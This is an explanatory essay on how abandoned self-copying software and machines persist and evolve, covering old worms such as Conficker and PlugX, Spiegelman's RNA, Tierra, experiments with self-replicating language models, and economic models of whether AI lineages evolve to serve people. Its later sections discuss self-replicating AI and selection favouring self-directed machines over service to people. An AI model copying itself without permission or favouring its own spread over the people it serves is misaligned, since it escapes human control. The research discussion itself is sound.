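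Antivirus software does not seem to explain the decline of the Jerusalem virus, though it is the more obvious explanation. Even old antivirus programs could detect all the common viruses, and some of those viruses were becoming more common while Jerusalem declined. White and colleagues, who produced antivirus software, admit that they would have liked it to be the explanation.

A mass clean-up in 1992 didn't have a lasting effect either. Newspapers and television had warned that a virus called Michelangelo could wipe the disks of millions of computers on 6 March. People queued for antivirus software, and they found about three times as many copies of Stoned as of Michelangelo. Reports of viruses fell for a few months and then rose again, because removing many copies at once doesn't change β or δ for long. A virus that was above the threshold can therefore recover from the copies that people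 missed.

Spafford overestimated the viruses of his own time when he forecast that they would keep spreading for many years. Jerusalem had almost disappeared from IBM's sample within a year or so, and Form, the most common virus of 1995, depended on floppy disks, which few people now use.

### Conficker without its operators

White and colleagues observed that network worms, unlike viruses on disks, had so far disappeared within days. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and lasted much longer. A group of companies and researchers soon took over most of the web addresses that infected computers contacted for instructions. The operators still reached some of the computers in March 2009, and in April they used the worm to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people.

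After that, Conficker's operators went quiet. A year later, Prince (2010) reported in *Conficker* that the security researcher Mikko Hyppönen now considered the worm's network a "headless botnet", a network of infected computers with nobody in charge. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the operators losing interest and how much to the sinkhole locking them out, but either way they no longer got any use from the infected computers.

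The best measurements come from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), which analysed the sinkhole's records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The records contain internet addresses, and one computer may have many addresses over time. German providers typically changed a customer's address every day, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so counting every address seen in a week would have greatly overstated the number of infected computers in Germany. Asghari and colleagues instead used the average number of different addresses per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but gives a fair picture of growth and decline.

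In most countries the number of infected computers peaked around the end of 2010, about 20 months after the operators' last known use of the worm and nearly two years after Microsoft and others had released all the fixes. For much of that time *s* was at least as high as *d* while *u* was zero, so new infections must have been replacing the ones that owners removed.

The number of Conficker infections then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, but by only 23 per cent in some countries and over 50 per cent in others. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study. The arrests of people connected with the worm don't explain the decline, which had already begun. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable computers.

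Other counts are harder to compare. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the total at well over six million systems in 2010. CyberScoop (2017) reported 2,564,618 infections in a single year, citing the security company Trend Micro. A total for a whole year can include the same computer several times and will be larger than the number infected on any one day, so this figure doesn't show that the worm had recovered.

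If the decline had continued at 37 per cent a year, the number of infected machines would have fallen from a million in 2014 to about 4,000 by late 2026. At 23 per cent a year, it would have fallen to about 43,000. Either projection could easily be too low, since owners presumably cleaned or replaced the easiest machines first.

Countries that ran national campaigns to clean up infected computers, such as Germany and Japan, did not do measurably better than similar countries that didn't. One possible reason is that internet providers saw little point in paying to remove a worm that no longer did anything. A worm may therefore last longer after its operators leave, because people have less reason to remove a harmless infection.

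### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

PlugX is a family of spying software, and one version, a worm dating from about July 2020, copies itself onto USB sticks. The US Justice Department says that the Chinese government paid a group of hackers to develop a version of PlugX, so it began with a functional niche. The worm's operators later gave up the internet address that infected computers contacted for instructions.

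In September 2023 two researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired that address for $7. They had expected a few thousand infected computers, according to The Record. Aimé and Meslay (2024) reported in *Unplugging PlugX* that between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses were contacting it each day. Over six months they saw more than 2.5 million addresses from over 170 countries. The daily figure is the better guide to the number of infected computers, because the six-month total counts a computer again when its address changes.

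This is weaker evidence than Conficker's record. It shows that a great many copies were still running, but six months is a short time, and the counts don't show how many infections were new. However, Aimé and Meslay thought that spreading by USB stick made the worm "nearly unstoppable".

Whoever controlled the address could also make the worm delete itself. This meant changing other people's computers without their permission, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. Thirty-four countries asked for records of their infected networks, and ten went ahead with a clean-up supervised by French prosecutors and police. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports 59,475 clean-up messages to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the FBI deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks between August 2024 and 3 January 2025.

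Even if these two figures don't overlap, they add up to only about a tenth of the addresses that Sekoia had been seeing every day. The clean-up also relied mainly on a command that removes the worm from a computer but leaves it on any USB stick. An infected stick could sit in a drawer for years and still spread the worm when somebody plugs it in.

### Computers that people keep for other reasons

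Old worms were still spreading in 2026, mainly in places where computers last a long time. In *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026), Carhart and Hoff of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, describe Conficker and other old worms in factories, refineries and similar sites. Carhart adds in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) that finding 10 to 70 different worms at one site is not unusual.

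Dragos sees the networks whose owners ask for help, so its experience can't establish how common these infections are, but it does show why they persist. An office may replace its computers every three to seven years, while a refinery that installed a control system in 2003 may still be using it with the same version of Windows. Replacing the system could cost millions and stop production. The company that made it may no longer exist, and the engineer who understood it may have retired or died.

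The refinery's owners therefore power the computer, repair it and protect it from change because they need the refinery, and this also helps the worm persist. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) concerns a similar case, a Conficker infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany in 2016. A power company will put great effort into keeping a nuclear plant's computers running, which can unintentionally preserve Conficker.

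Isolation can also help a worm persist. WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, stops spreading if it can reach a particular web address. A researcher slowed the outbreak by registering that address. On an industrial network with no internet connection, WannaCry can't reach the address, so it keeps spreading. After engineers clean such a network, a contractor may reinfect it by plugging in an infected laptop or USB stick. Carhart and Hoff say that some customers call Dragos after two or three expensive cleanup attempts have failed.

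Many of the home computers that kept Conficker going were neglected rather than indispensable. Other things being equal, the peak number of infections relative to the number of people using vulnerable versions of Windows was 5.5 times as high in countries with a lot of unlicensed software as in countries with little. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries, Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of vulnerable Windows versions, which suggests that its victims were slower than other people to upgrade. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others cleaned their computers and soon caught the worm again.

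The worms' niche shrinks as people retire the machines that host them. Carhart and Hoff report that the worms also make aging systems increasingly unstable, which gives owners a reason to finally remove the infections.

### Why abandoned worms don't adapt

Bacteria in a hospital evolve resistance to antibiotics within years, but the Conficker worm stopped changing when its authors stopped updating it. They had released a second version, with new ways of spreading, less than two months after the worm appeared, and a third in March 2009. Although Conficker infected millions of computers while antivirus companies worked to remove it, Carhart and Hoff write that it is "still the same malware we dealt with in 2009".

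Computer worms rarely improve through copying errors, because computers copy files almost perfectly and a random change to an ordinary program usually breaks it. Suppose a worm makes ten million copies, one copy in a million contains an error, and one error in a thousand is an improvement. There would be ten altered copies and a 1 per cent chance of a single improvement. These rates are invented, but copying errors are much more common in biology. The gut bacterium *E. coli* mutates roughly once in a thousand divisions, so ten million divisions would produce about 10,000 mutants.

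Spafford found more than a dozen variants of some PC viruses, a few of which differed by only two or three instructions. Programmers had made these mutation-like changes, usually to avoid detection or to do a different kind of damage. The closest thing he found to natural variation was two strains of a Macintosh virus that sometimes combined into a new form, which usually couldn't copy itself.

He also thought that a virus able to evolve would have to be enormous, probably bigger than the operating system it ran on. Tierra suggests otherwise, since its programs were tiny and did evolve. But its simulated computer was designed to make copying errors, and its programming language could tolerate them. Ordinary computers have neither feature, so the obstacle to evolution seems to be the computing environment more than the size of the program.

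Selection acts on computer viruses in the wild, even without natural mutation. About 10 per cent of the PC viruses known in 1995 infected the part of a disk that starts the computer, and Windows usually ran normally on a computer infected with one. These viruses caused about half of all incidents in the early 1990s and nearly 90 per cent by mid-1995. This unplanned shift resulted from selection for replication among variants that people had written.

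Programmers then copied and altered the viruses that worked, as Hellraiser did with Jerusalem. Computer viruses as a group have therefore kept up with forty years of new machines, as living parasites keep up with their hosts. A single virus without an author can spread through the computers it already suits, but it can't follow its victims to a different kind of computer. Abandoned worms are good evidence that a useless replicator can last for many years in surroundings that suit it, but poor evidence that it could adapt if those surroundings changed.

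An operator doesn't guarantee success either. Sality has been spreading since 2003, and CircleID reports that it once gave its operator access to as many as a million computers. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) put the number at just over 15,000 by 31 August 2026, when police and security companies cut the operator off. Gridinsoft's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* cites a later figure of more than 33,000. The operation left the worm on those computers, so Sality is now abandoned too, and further counts should show how much it depended on its operator.

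## What replicators keep and lose when selection changes

Abandoned computer worms change little because their copies hardly ever vary. Researchers have made replicators that do vary, in test tubes and in computers, and have chosen what selection acts on. These experiments give some idea of what would happen to a useful machine that kept copying itself after people stopped caring what it did, and to a self-copying machine that people bred only for its work.

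### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues at the University of Illinois worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are on a strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) about 3,600 units long. These genes encode the virus's coat and part of replicase, the enzyme that copies the strand. Spiegelman's group put the RNA in a test tube with ready-made replicase and the ingredients for new strands, so the RNA could multiply without making the coat or the enzyme.

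Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to RNA molecules if the only demand on them was "the Biblical injunction, multiply". They let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, moved 8 per cent of the mixture to a fresh tube, and repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. Along the way they cut the time in each tube to 5 minutes, so that the strands that finished copying first were most likely to reach the next tube.

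After the fourth transfer, the RNA made in the tubes could no longer produce viruses. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83 per cent of their length. The enzyme was making RNA 2.6 times as fast, and each copy needed only 17 per cent as much RNA, so the number of strands grew about 15 times as fast (2.6 / 0.17).

Two years earlier, Spiegelman had wanted to show that RNA made in a test tube could infect bacteria. The RNA could still infect them after 15 transfers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*. He wasn't selecting for speed then, which probably explains why the RNA kept its genes for longer.

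*Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had none of its three original genes but still had the sequence that the enzyme replicase recognises. As *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, replicase did the copying, so any strand without that sequence left no copies. The RNA had become much better at multiplying in Spiegelman's tubes but could no longer make a virus, its only way of getting from one bacterium to another.

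Selection could also add abilities. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, cut the supply of one ingredient to a fiftieth and then a hundredth of the usual amount. After 50 transfers, the RNA doubled every 1.16 minutes under the harsher condition, while an earlier variant took 1.81 minutes. In another experiment, they added a compound that slows copying, and the doubling time fell from 4.1 minutes to 2.0 over 19 transfers. The RNA's length changed little in either case. The replicase makes frequent mistakes, which produced many variants for selection to act on. In the review *Protein engineering* (2026), Chang Liu attributes the speed of the original experiment to this high error rate.

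### Programs that lost their copying code

Tom Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes his Tierra system, which began with an 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself. The program found the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, reserved that much memory and called a routine that copied it there one instruction at a time. The simulated computer flipped a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

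In Tierra, one flipped bit in instruction 42 could turn the marker for the copying routine into a second end marker. The program would then measure its length as 45 instructions and produce offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but programs could run (though not overwrite) one another's code, so they could use any copying routine within a few hundred instructions.

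The parasites therefore lost their copying machinery under selection for replication, because they could use a neighbour's. They were also shorter, so each copy took less time. When they became too common, most had no host nearby, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered. In some runs, a new kind of program appeared that captured the parasites' processing time to copy itself, which drove the parasites to extinction.

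Programs that could copy themselves without a host shrank as well. The shortest was 22 instructions long and needed 146 processing steps to make a copy, compared with 839 for the original. In other runs, the programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions.

The shrinking depended on how Ray shared out processing time. When every program got the same amount, short programs made more copies. When he gave longer programs proportionally more, so that length made no difference, the populations in his long runs eventually jumped to lengths of 400 to 800 instructions. Selection for replication quickly removes useless material that slows copying, as it did in Spiegelman's tubes, but material that hinders replication very little can stay for a long time, as selfish DNA does.

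Ray wrote that his programs "do no useful work", so they had no useful abilities to lose.

### A language model that trains its offspring

Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden gave his replicators a story to carry, facts to know and a game to play. The replicators of Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, are very small language models, programs that learn to predict text. What a language model has learned is stored in numbers called weights, and a model can't normally read its own. Hintze's models reproduce instead by writing out a "genome", a piece of text that serves both as a computer program and as a lesson:

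1. Software that Hintze calls "the box" prompts a model with the words "Let there be life!", and the model writes its genome.
2. The box runs the genome as a program, which sets up a new, untrained model.
3. The program trains the new model on the genome's own text until the model can repeat it.
4. The box prompts the new model with the same words, and the cycle starts again.

The box picks each character at random, using the probabilities that the model assigns, so a model that gives the correct character a probability slightly below 1 sometimes produces a wrong one, which is a mutation. Accuracy matters a great deal because the genome is long; Hintze's first one had 1,791 characters. A model that got each character right 99.99 per cent of the time would copy it perfectly in about 84 per cent of attempts, but at 99.9 per cent accuracy it would do so in only about 17 per cent.

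Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the first genome, which worked. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations, and 43 of the 60 were exact copies. He then asked nine leading models to write a genome, and five produced one that replicated for at least two generations. This time, the provider's filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5. Two of seven mid-sized models with downloadable weights also succeeded, but none of the 18 models he ran on his own computers did.

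### Why most changes are fatal

The other 17 offspring all failed to reproduce. In one, an error changed the name of the file where the program saved the new model, so the box couldn't find it. Drexler predicted this for machines in a 1989 paper on the differences between biological and mechanical systems. According to his later summary, quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, a system can evolve only if it regularly survives substantial, uncoordinated changes and sometimes benefits from them. Living things can do this because their ancestors had to. Engineers can change many parts at once, so their designs don't need this tolerance and usually lack it.

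Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* uses a plumbing example to show why mutations are unlikely to improve a machine. Upgrading a machine from quarter-inch to half-inch pipes also requires new fittings, valves and supports. A mutation that widened only the pipe would make the machine leak, and ten matching mutations are very unlikely to happen together. Drexler therefore concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that people could build a self-replicating machine without making it able to evolve, and that making it able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

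The Foresight Institute replies that mutations occur in the genome rather than in the finished machine. The genome might contain a single number for pipe size, which the building process uses to determine the fittings, valves and supports. One mutation would then change them all together. The important question is whether small changes to the instructions often produce another working machine.

Hintze's next design did almost exactly this. He added 48 lines, which he called genes, each containing a small sum. Together the sums set the size of the new model, how fast it learned and how long it trained, and the program adjusted everything else to fit. Python ignores these lines when it runs the genome, and the part of the program that reads them skips any it can't parse. A mutation in a gene could therefore change how well the new model learned but not crash the program.

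Drexler seems to be right about ordinary code, and the Foresight Institute seems to be right that a designer can get round the problem. Hintze's genes tolerated errors because he had designed them to. Ray also needed a special programming language for Tierra, with only 32 possible instructions. He estimated that an ordinary processor with 32-bit instructions effectively has about four billion, nearly all of them useless in any given place. Both men managed this fairly easily, and Ray's language worked at the first attempt, so deliberately making software evolvable may be less challenging than Drexler expected. Evolvability also does not strictly separate living things from machines. Calcott (2014) argues that complex evolved and engineered systems share structural features that affect how easily they can change.

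### Better copies and a fatal shortcut

With the genes in place, Hintze could test whether selection would improve a bad replicator. He started with one that copied itself exactly only 5.5 per cent of the time and let a population of 100 evolve. Each replicator could run 40 trillion calculations. The original used 15.6 trillion to train itself and 1 trillion to make each copy, so it made 24 copies, of which only one or two were exact.

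After 16 generations, 92 per cent of copies were exact and the average replicator left about 20 of them. The population had nearly failed in the first three generations after the start, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce.

Two mutations caused most of the improvement. Each deleted the line break between two genes, which made the combined line unreadable and disabled both genes. The first mutation made the model slightly larger, and the second made it learn two and a half times as fast. Every working replicator in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

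In another experiment, Hintze chose parents only by how little they had trained, without checking whether their offspring worked. By generation 17, a mutant with destroyed genes that hardly trained at all was the parent of 99 of the next 100 replicators. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

### A story, a hundred facts and a game

Hintze then followed three single lineages for longer, adding something different to each genome. At each step he tested a few offspring and continued with the best. In the first two lineages, he scored them by

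F = A² / C

where A is the share of offspring that could reproduce and C is the computing cost of a copy. He squared A because producing a grandchild takes two successful rounds of copying. Nothing in the formula rewards a replicator for what it knows.

The first lineage carried a shortened version of "Moxon's Master", Ambrose Bierce's story about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. Over 300 steps, the resources needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the models lost attention, a component that language models use to relate one part of a text to another. These models didn't need it to recite the genome. The story lost its title, "answer" became "answe", and the text shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Hintze treats the changes to the story as drift, but selection may have contributed to the shrinking, since most of it came from two large deletions that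 reduced the resources needed for every later copy.

The second lineage carried 100 questions with answers, such as the number of hearts in an octopus, and the program trained each new model to answer them. The original model answered all 100 correctly. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the lines, mostly in the question, and the model answered 84 correctly. At that rate, half the lines would have changed after roughly 690 steps.

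For the third lineage, Hintze selected only for skill at a simple computer game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The player has a blind spot, so it must remember what it saw a moment earlier. A row of 64 letters in the genome determined what it did in each situation, and Hintze had the program vary about four of these letters in each copy. The first player handled just under half of the 80 test rounds correctly. At step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics chip, the lineage produced a perfect player.

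Meanwhile, its copying machinery got worse. In many of the offspring, a mutation at step 2 disabled the rule for when to stop training, which doubled the resources needed to make a copy. Another mutation at step 97 damaged the code that varied the player's instructions, so it could no longer write three of the twelve possible letters. Neither fault affected play, so neither changed Hintze's score.

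On average, 16 of 20 offspring were still identical to their parent apart from the player's letters. Hintze kept copying from failing altogether by continuing only with replicators that could produce at least one working offspring. If he had copied the best players himself, nothing would have stopped the copying machinery from breaking down completely, just as domestic silk moths have lost the ability to fly.

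The useful content decayed when Hintze selected for copying, and the copying machinery decayed when he selected for a task. Each result comes from a single lineage, so the rates could easily differ in another run, but both results fit what happened elsewhere. Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes once only speed mattered, and RepRap's designers reduced the share of its own parts that the printer could make once buyers cared more about print quality.

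A self-copying machine that people abandoned would therefore tend to lose the abilities they had valued, unless those abilities also helped it copy itself or were difficult to delete. Some abilities would be useful both to people and for copying. Writing software, for example, might be as necessary for copying an AI agent that pays for its own computing as replicase was for copying the RNA. In Hintze's experiment, playing the block game contributed nothing to copying, which makes it an unusually clear example of an ability useful only to people.

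### When copying is perfect

Drift needs copying errors, and digital copying can avoid them almost entirely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, uses this fact to argue that machines able to copy themselves might never evolve much. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, starts from Price's equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology:

change in a population's average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

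Covariance measures how far two things vary together. Suppose half of a population has some trait and leaves three copies each, while the other half lacks it and leaves one. The average is two, so their relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. The covariance between the trait and relative fitness is 0.25, which equals the rise in the share with the trait, from 50 to 75 per cent. If all the replicators are identical, the covariance is zero, no matter how hard they compete or how scarce resources are.

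Yudkowsky applies this to microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute had earlier proposed encrypting the machines' instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole text and no mutant would work. Freitas and Merkle describe a similar safeguard that uses a checksum, a number calculated from the instructions. If the number is wrong, copying stops.

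A self-replicating machine could pass on some faults even if its blueprint never changed. For example, a badly made robot arm might build other arms with the same fault. Yudkowsky doubts that this would matter much. In his example, a fault saves a machine one atom, so it copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, a difference too small for selection to have much effect. He also expects such machines to run out of material after relatively few generations, before selection could produce anything complicated.

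A reader replied in the comments that a dangerous change need not be complicated. If a mutation breaks the circuit that stops one machine from replicating, and that machine and its descendants double every hour while the others stay switched off, there will be more than a million of them in 20 hours. This is a good objection, because random errors are much more likely to break things than to build them, and losing a part can be an advantage. Both mutations that rescued Hintze's population were of this kind. The objection is much weaker if encryption or a checksum makes every mutant fail.

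Hintze also tried copying the weights directly, which takes much less computation than training a new model each time. The weights now served as the genome and produced a program that copied them, changed a few at random and contained instructions for playing the block game. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for success at the game.

None of the players became very good. They began with 50 per cent of the rounds right and reached 57 to 60 per cent on average. Most random changes that affected the program damaged its copying code, and most populations died out at the highest mutation rate. Populations in Tierra had also often died out when mutations hit half or more of the programs in each generation.

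Twelve of the populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, two stray characters had commented out part of the line that altered the weights, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. These perfect copiers took over because none of their offspring had fatal mutations. When Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, all 80 new populations died out.

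What helps a population persist can therefore hinder its evolution. The frozen populations were safe from fatal mutations but could not improve at the game. Freitas and Merkle use "units of selection" for replicators that multiply and pass on their features without varying, and "units of evolution" for those that also vary. If different exact copiers compete, the best will become more common, but no new kinds will appear.

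A useful machine that copied itself exactly could also keep its useful function long after anyone wanted it, because no copying errors would degrade it. But like an abandoned computer worm, it could not adapt if its surroundings changed.

### What it costs to copy a real language model

The models in these experiments had at most about 1.2 million weights and stored almost nothing except their own genomes. Hintze also tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a commercial language model with 600 million weights, which is very small for a model of that kind. Its makers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (pieces of words), more text than any genome could hold.

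The parent therefore had to train its child, a new model. It generated many random passages and trained the child to match the parent's predictions about them. It also trained the child to reproduce the genome, which contained the program for this whole process. Qwen3-0.6B could not write such a program, so Hintze first had to train it to reproduce one.

Teaching passed on the genome much better than the parent's knowledge. After about one billion tokens of practice, most of the child's attempts to reproduce the genome would have worked. After two billion, the child had only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing in seven standard tests. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41 per cent, though a straight line fits the results about as well. The loss came from incomplete teaching rather than selection, and he expects each generation to lose more. If every child kept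 a third of its parent's advantage, a grandchild would keep a ninth of its grandparent's.

Teaching a child model on two billion tokens took about two days on a rented professional chip, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a gaming card. Five times as much teaching would take 10 to 16 days, and a population of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one gaming card. The smallest model that wrote a working genome was 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. For now, any model that can write one is far too expensive to copy by teaching. An AI program that copies its own file avoids this expense and loses no knowledge, but it doesn't evolve.

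Hintze mentions an untested combination in which a model would copy its weights exactly, then train the copy further on a collection of texts the model had inherited and altered. This would take less computation than training a new model from scratch, and the copies would vary.

He is more worried about tiny replicators. He thinks somebody could already breed one to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks, and that it could adapt, unlike abandoned worms. It would still need other people's computers to run its genome and train every new copy, which the box did before.

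## Does dependence on people reward machines that serve them?

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI had no mathematical model. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and asked why anyone would "leap to such extreme conclusions" without one.

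Cowen wanted any model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI should evolve to please people, at least for a while. The second is that people can make deals that reward an AI system for good work, as they do with employees, and can stop investing in systems that shirk.

Several researchers have since modeled this, and they mostly find that needing people isn't enough to make machines serve them. Service helps a lineage spread only if people can tell which machines serve them and treat those machines better than the rest.

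### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) imagine an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software determines how many copies the machine makes of itself before it starts making goods for people. In an efficient economy, every machine makes one replacement and then makes only consumer goods.

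A copying error might produce a machine that makes an average of 1.1 copies instead of one. If nobody noticed, each such machine would have over 100 descendants after 50 generations, while an ordinary machine would still have one. People would get fewer and fewer goods as these machines spread.

Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. If buyers can read the software, they pay nothing for machines that copy themselves too much, so a firm that owns one has no reason to supply electricity for extra copies. The lineage then stays rare or dies out.

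Slightly imperfect inspection is not good enough. Suppose inspectors can misjudge the number of copies by up to 0.1 either way, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit, and buyers destroy a machine's copies whenever the reading is above 1.1. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so it never gets such a reading. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets one about an eighth of the time, so it leaves only 0.92 on average. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies gets one only once in 200 times, so it leaves about 1.005. Machines that make slightly more copies than ordinary ones therefore spread. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines.

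This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that errors near the limit are rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would get a suspicious reading 5 per cent of the time, and its lineage would die out. The second is that running a machine costs nothing except electricity. In the final state, electricity and machines are both worthless, so firms lose nothing by running machines that produce nothing for anyone. If running them had any other cost, even a small one, firms would do better to switch them off.

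In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post about an early draft, Cowen wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He suggested that rising costs might stop the machines from multiplying indefinitely, and that the machines might grow at one another's expense instead of people's.

### Service as insurance

Lo and Zhao ask whether machines that depend on people will evolve to serve them, which is closer to Butler's question. Their answer relies on the fact that copies of the same AI system can all fail at once.

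In a companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give a simpler example of why this matters. They imagine many copies of an AI agent, each of which must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations, only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent, only those that followed the rule do.

A copy has the best chance of succeeding if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage disappears the first time the rule matters. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. Each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, but some copies always survive.

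Lo and Zhao apply this reasoning to AI systems that sometimes need people to rescue them. A lineage in their model is a set of copies with the same inherited policy, such as a family of AI models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year. In each cycle, a copy can either put all its resources into making more copies, which Lo and Zhao call being self-directed, or give up a share c of them to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure.

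In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy leaves m copies. With probability p, however, a shock such as a power failure or a fault in shared software stops every copy in the lineage. Each copy then leaves h_A copies through the lineage's own ability to restore itself, and h_H more if people help it.

People try to help the copies that have served them. They help a serving copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s = 1 means perfect accuracy and s = 0.5 means that service makes no difference. (This s is an accuracy, not the rate of self-copying that the letter stood for earlier.) The average numbers of copies are then:

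| | Shock (probability p) | Normal cycle (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving copy | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed copy | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Service is a kind of insurance. It slows copying in normal cycles and helps after a shock. If people reward service only by helping after shocks, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which the share of copies serving people is

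p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where r = 2s − 1 is the difference between a serving copy's chance of help and a self-directed copy's. A result below 0 means that no copies serve, and a result above 1 means that all of them do.

The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are more common and falls when serving people takes more resources. The second term accounts for people mistakenly helping some self-directed copies, which get the benefit of the insurance without serving anyone. The third term reflects the lineage's ability to restore itself, since a lineage that can recover alone has less need to earn human help.

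Suppose a shock comes once in 50 cycles (p = 0.02) and serving people uses a tenth of a copy's resources (c = 0.10). The first term is then 0.2. Even if people judge perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself at all, selection favours service by only 20 per cent of copies. With h_H = 1 and m = 1.5, a lineage with that share would typically be about 13 times as large after 50 cycles as one in which every copy served people. If no copies served people, the lineage would disappear at the first shock.

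With 95 per cent accuracy and h_A at 5 per cent of h_H, the second and third terms each subtract about 5 percentage points, leaving about 9 per cent. The share reaches zero once h_A is about 20 per cent of h_H, however well people judge. People can then still restore five times as many copies as the lineage can, but earning their help no longer benefits the lineage on balance. The share is also zero if accuracy is below about 86 per cent, even if the lineage cannot restore itself.

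These figures assume that each copy chooses independently whether to serve. Copies of a commercial AI model run on the same weights and often on the same instructions, so they may well act alike. Lo and Zhao also work out the extreme case in which every copy in a lineage does the same thing in any given cycle. The lineage then has no mix of serving and non-serving copies to protect it, and selection favours either always serving or never serving.

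That makes service much harder to sustain, because the whole lineage now bears the burden of service in all 49 normal cycles for every shock. With the same p and c and perfect accuracy, selection favours full service only while h_A is below about 0.006 of h_H, instead of 0.20. If the lineage can't restore itself, people need to judge correctly more than 99.4 per cent of the time.

Nobody has a record of shocks from which to estimate p. Ordinary outages count only if they would wipe out every copy without restoration. If such failures are much rarer than once in 50 cycles, insurance alone will not sustain much service.

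### Benefits that everyone shares

A lineage gains nothing over its rivals by making people better off in general. Suppose its service helps people build more computers. Every AI lineage can then run more copies, including those that did nothing to help, but only the lineage that provided the service used resources on it. If people treat all lineages alike and serving takes 5 per cent of a lineage's resources each cycle, a lineage that always serves will fall to about 8 per cent of its original size relative to a self-directed rival over 50 cycles.

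Even if all the machines need people, each lineage does best by leaving it to other lineages to treat people kindly. This is the gap in Butler's conjecture that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them.

People can get much better results by paying for service as they receive it. Suppose that people also reward copies in normal cycles with a bonus of B times the usual growth m, and choose whom to reward with the same accuracy. Selection then favours full service if

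r × B is at least c

With 90 per cent accuracy, r is 0.8, so a bonus of 12.5 per cent offsets a 10 per cent loss from service in normal cycles, and service no longer depends on shocks. This is roughly what happens when customers pay for a useful product, and it expresses Cowen's first idea mathematically.

Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of values to see how often selection would favour enough service for AI to do people more good than harm. When lineages received help only after shocks and could not restore themselves, this happened in 2.4 per cent of cases. With a 20 per cent bonus in normal cycles, it happened in 36.4 per cent. The ranges of values were chosen for illustration, so these percentages aren't real-world probabilities. The comparison does suggest that a regular bonus matters much more than occasional help after shocks.

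Judging which systems deserve a reward takes effort, and people who don't bother may benefit from the results anyway. Lo and Zhao find that if everyone benefits equally, careful judges gradually disappear, and the incentive for AI to serve people disappears with them. If careful judges keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful judging can persist, but only if enough people do it to begin with.

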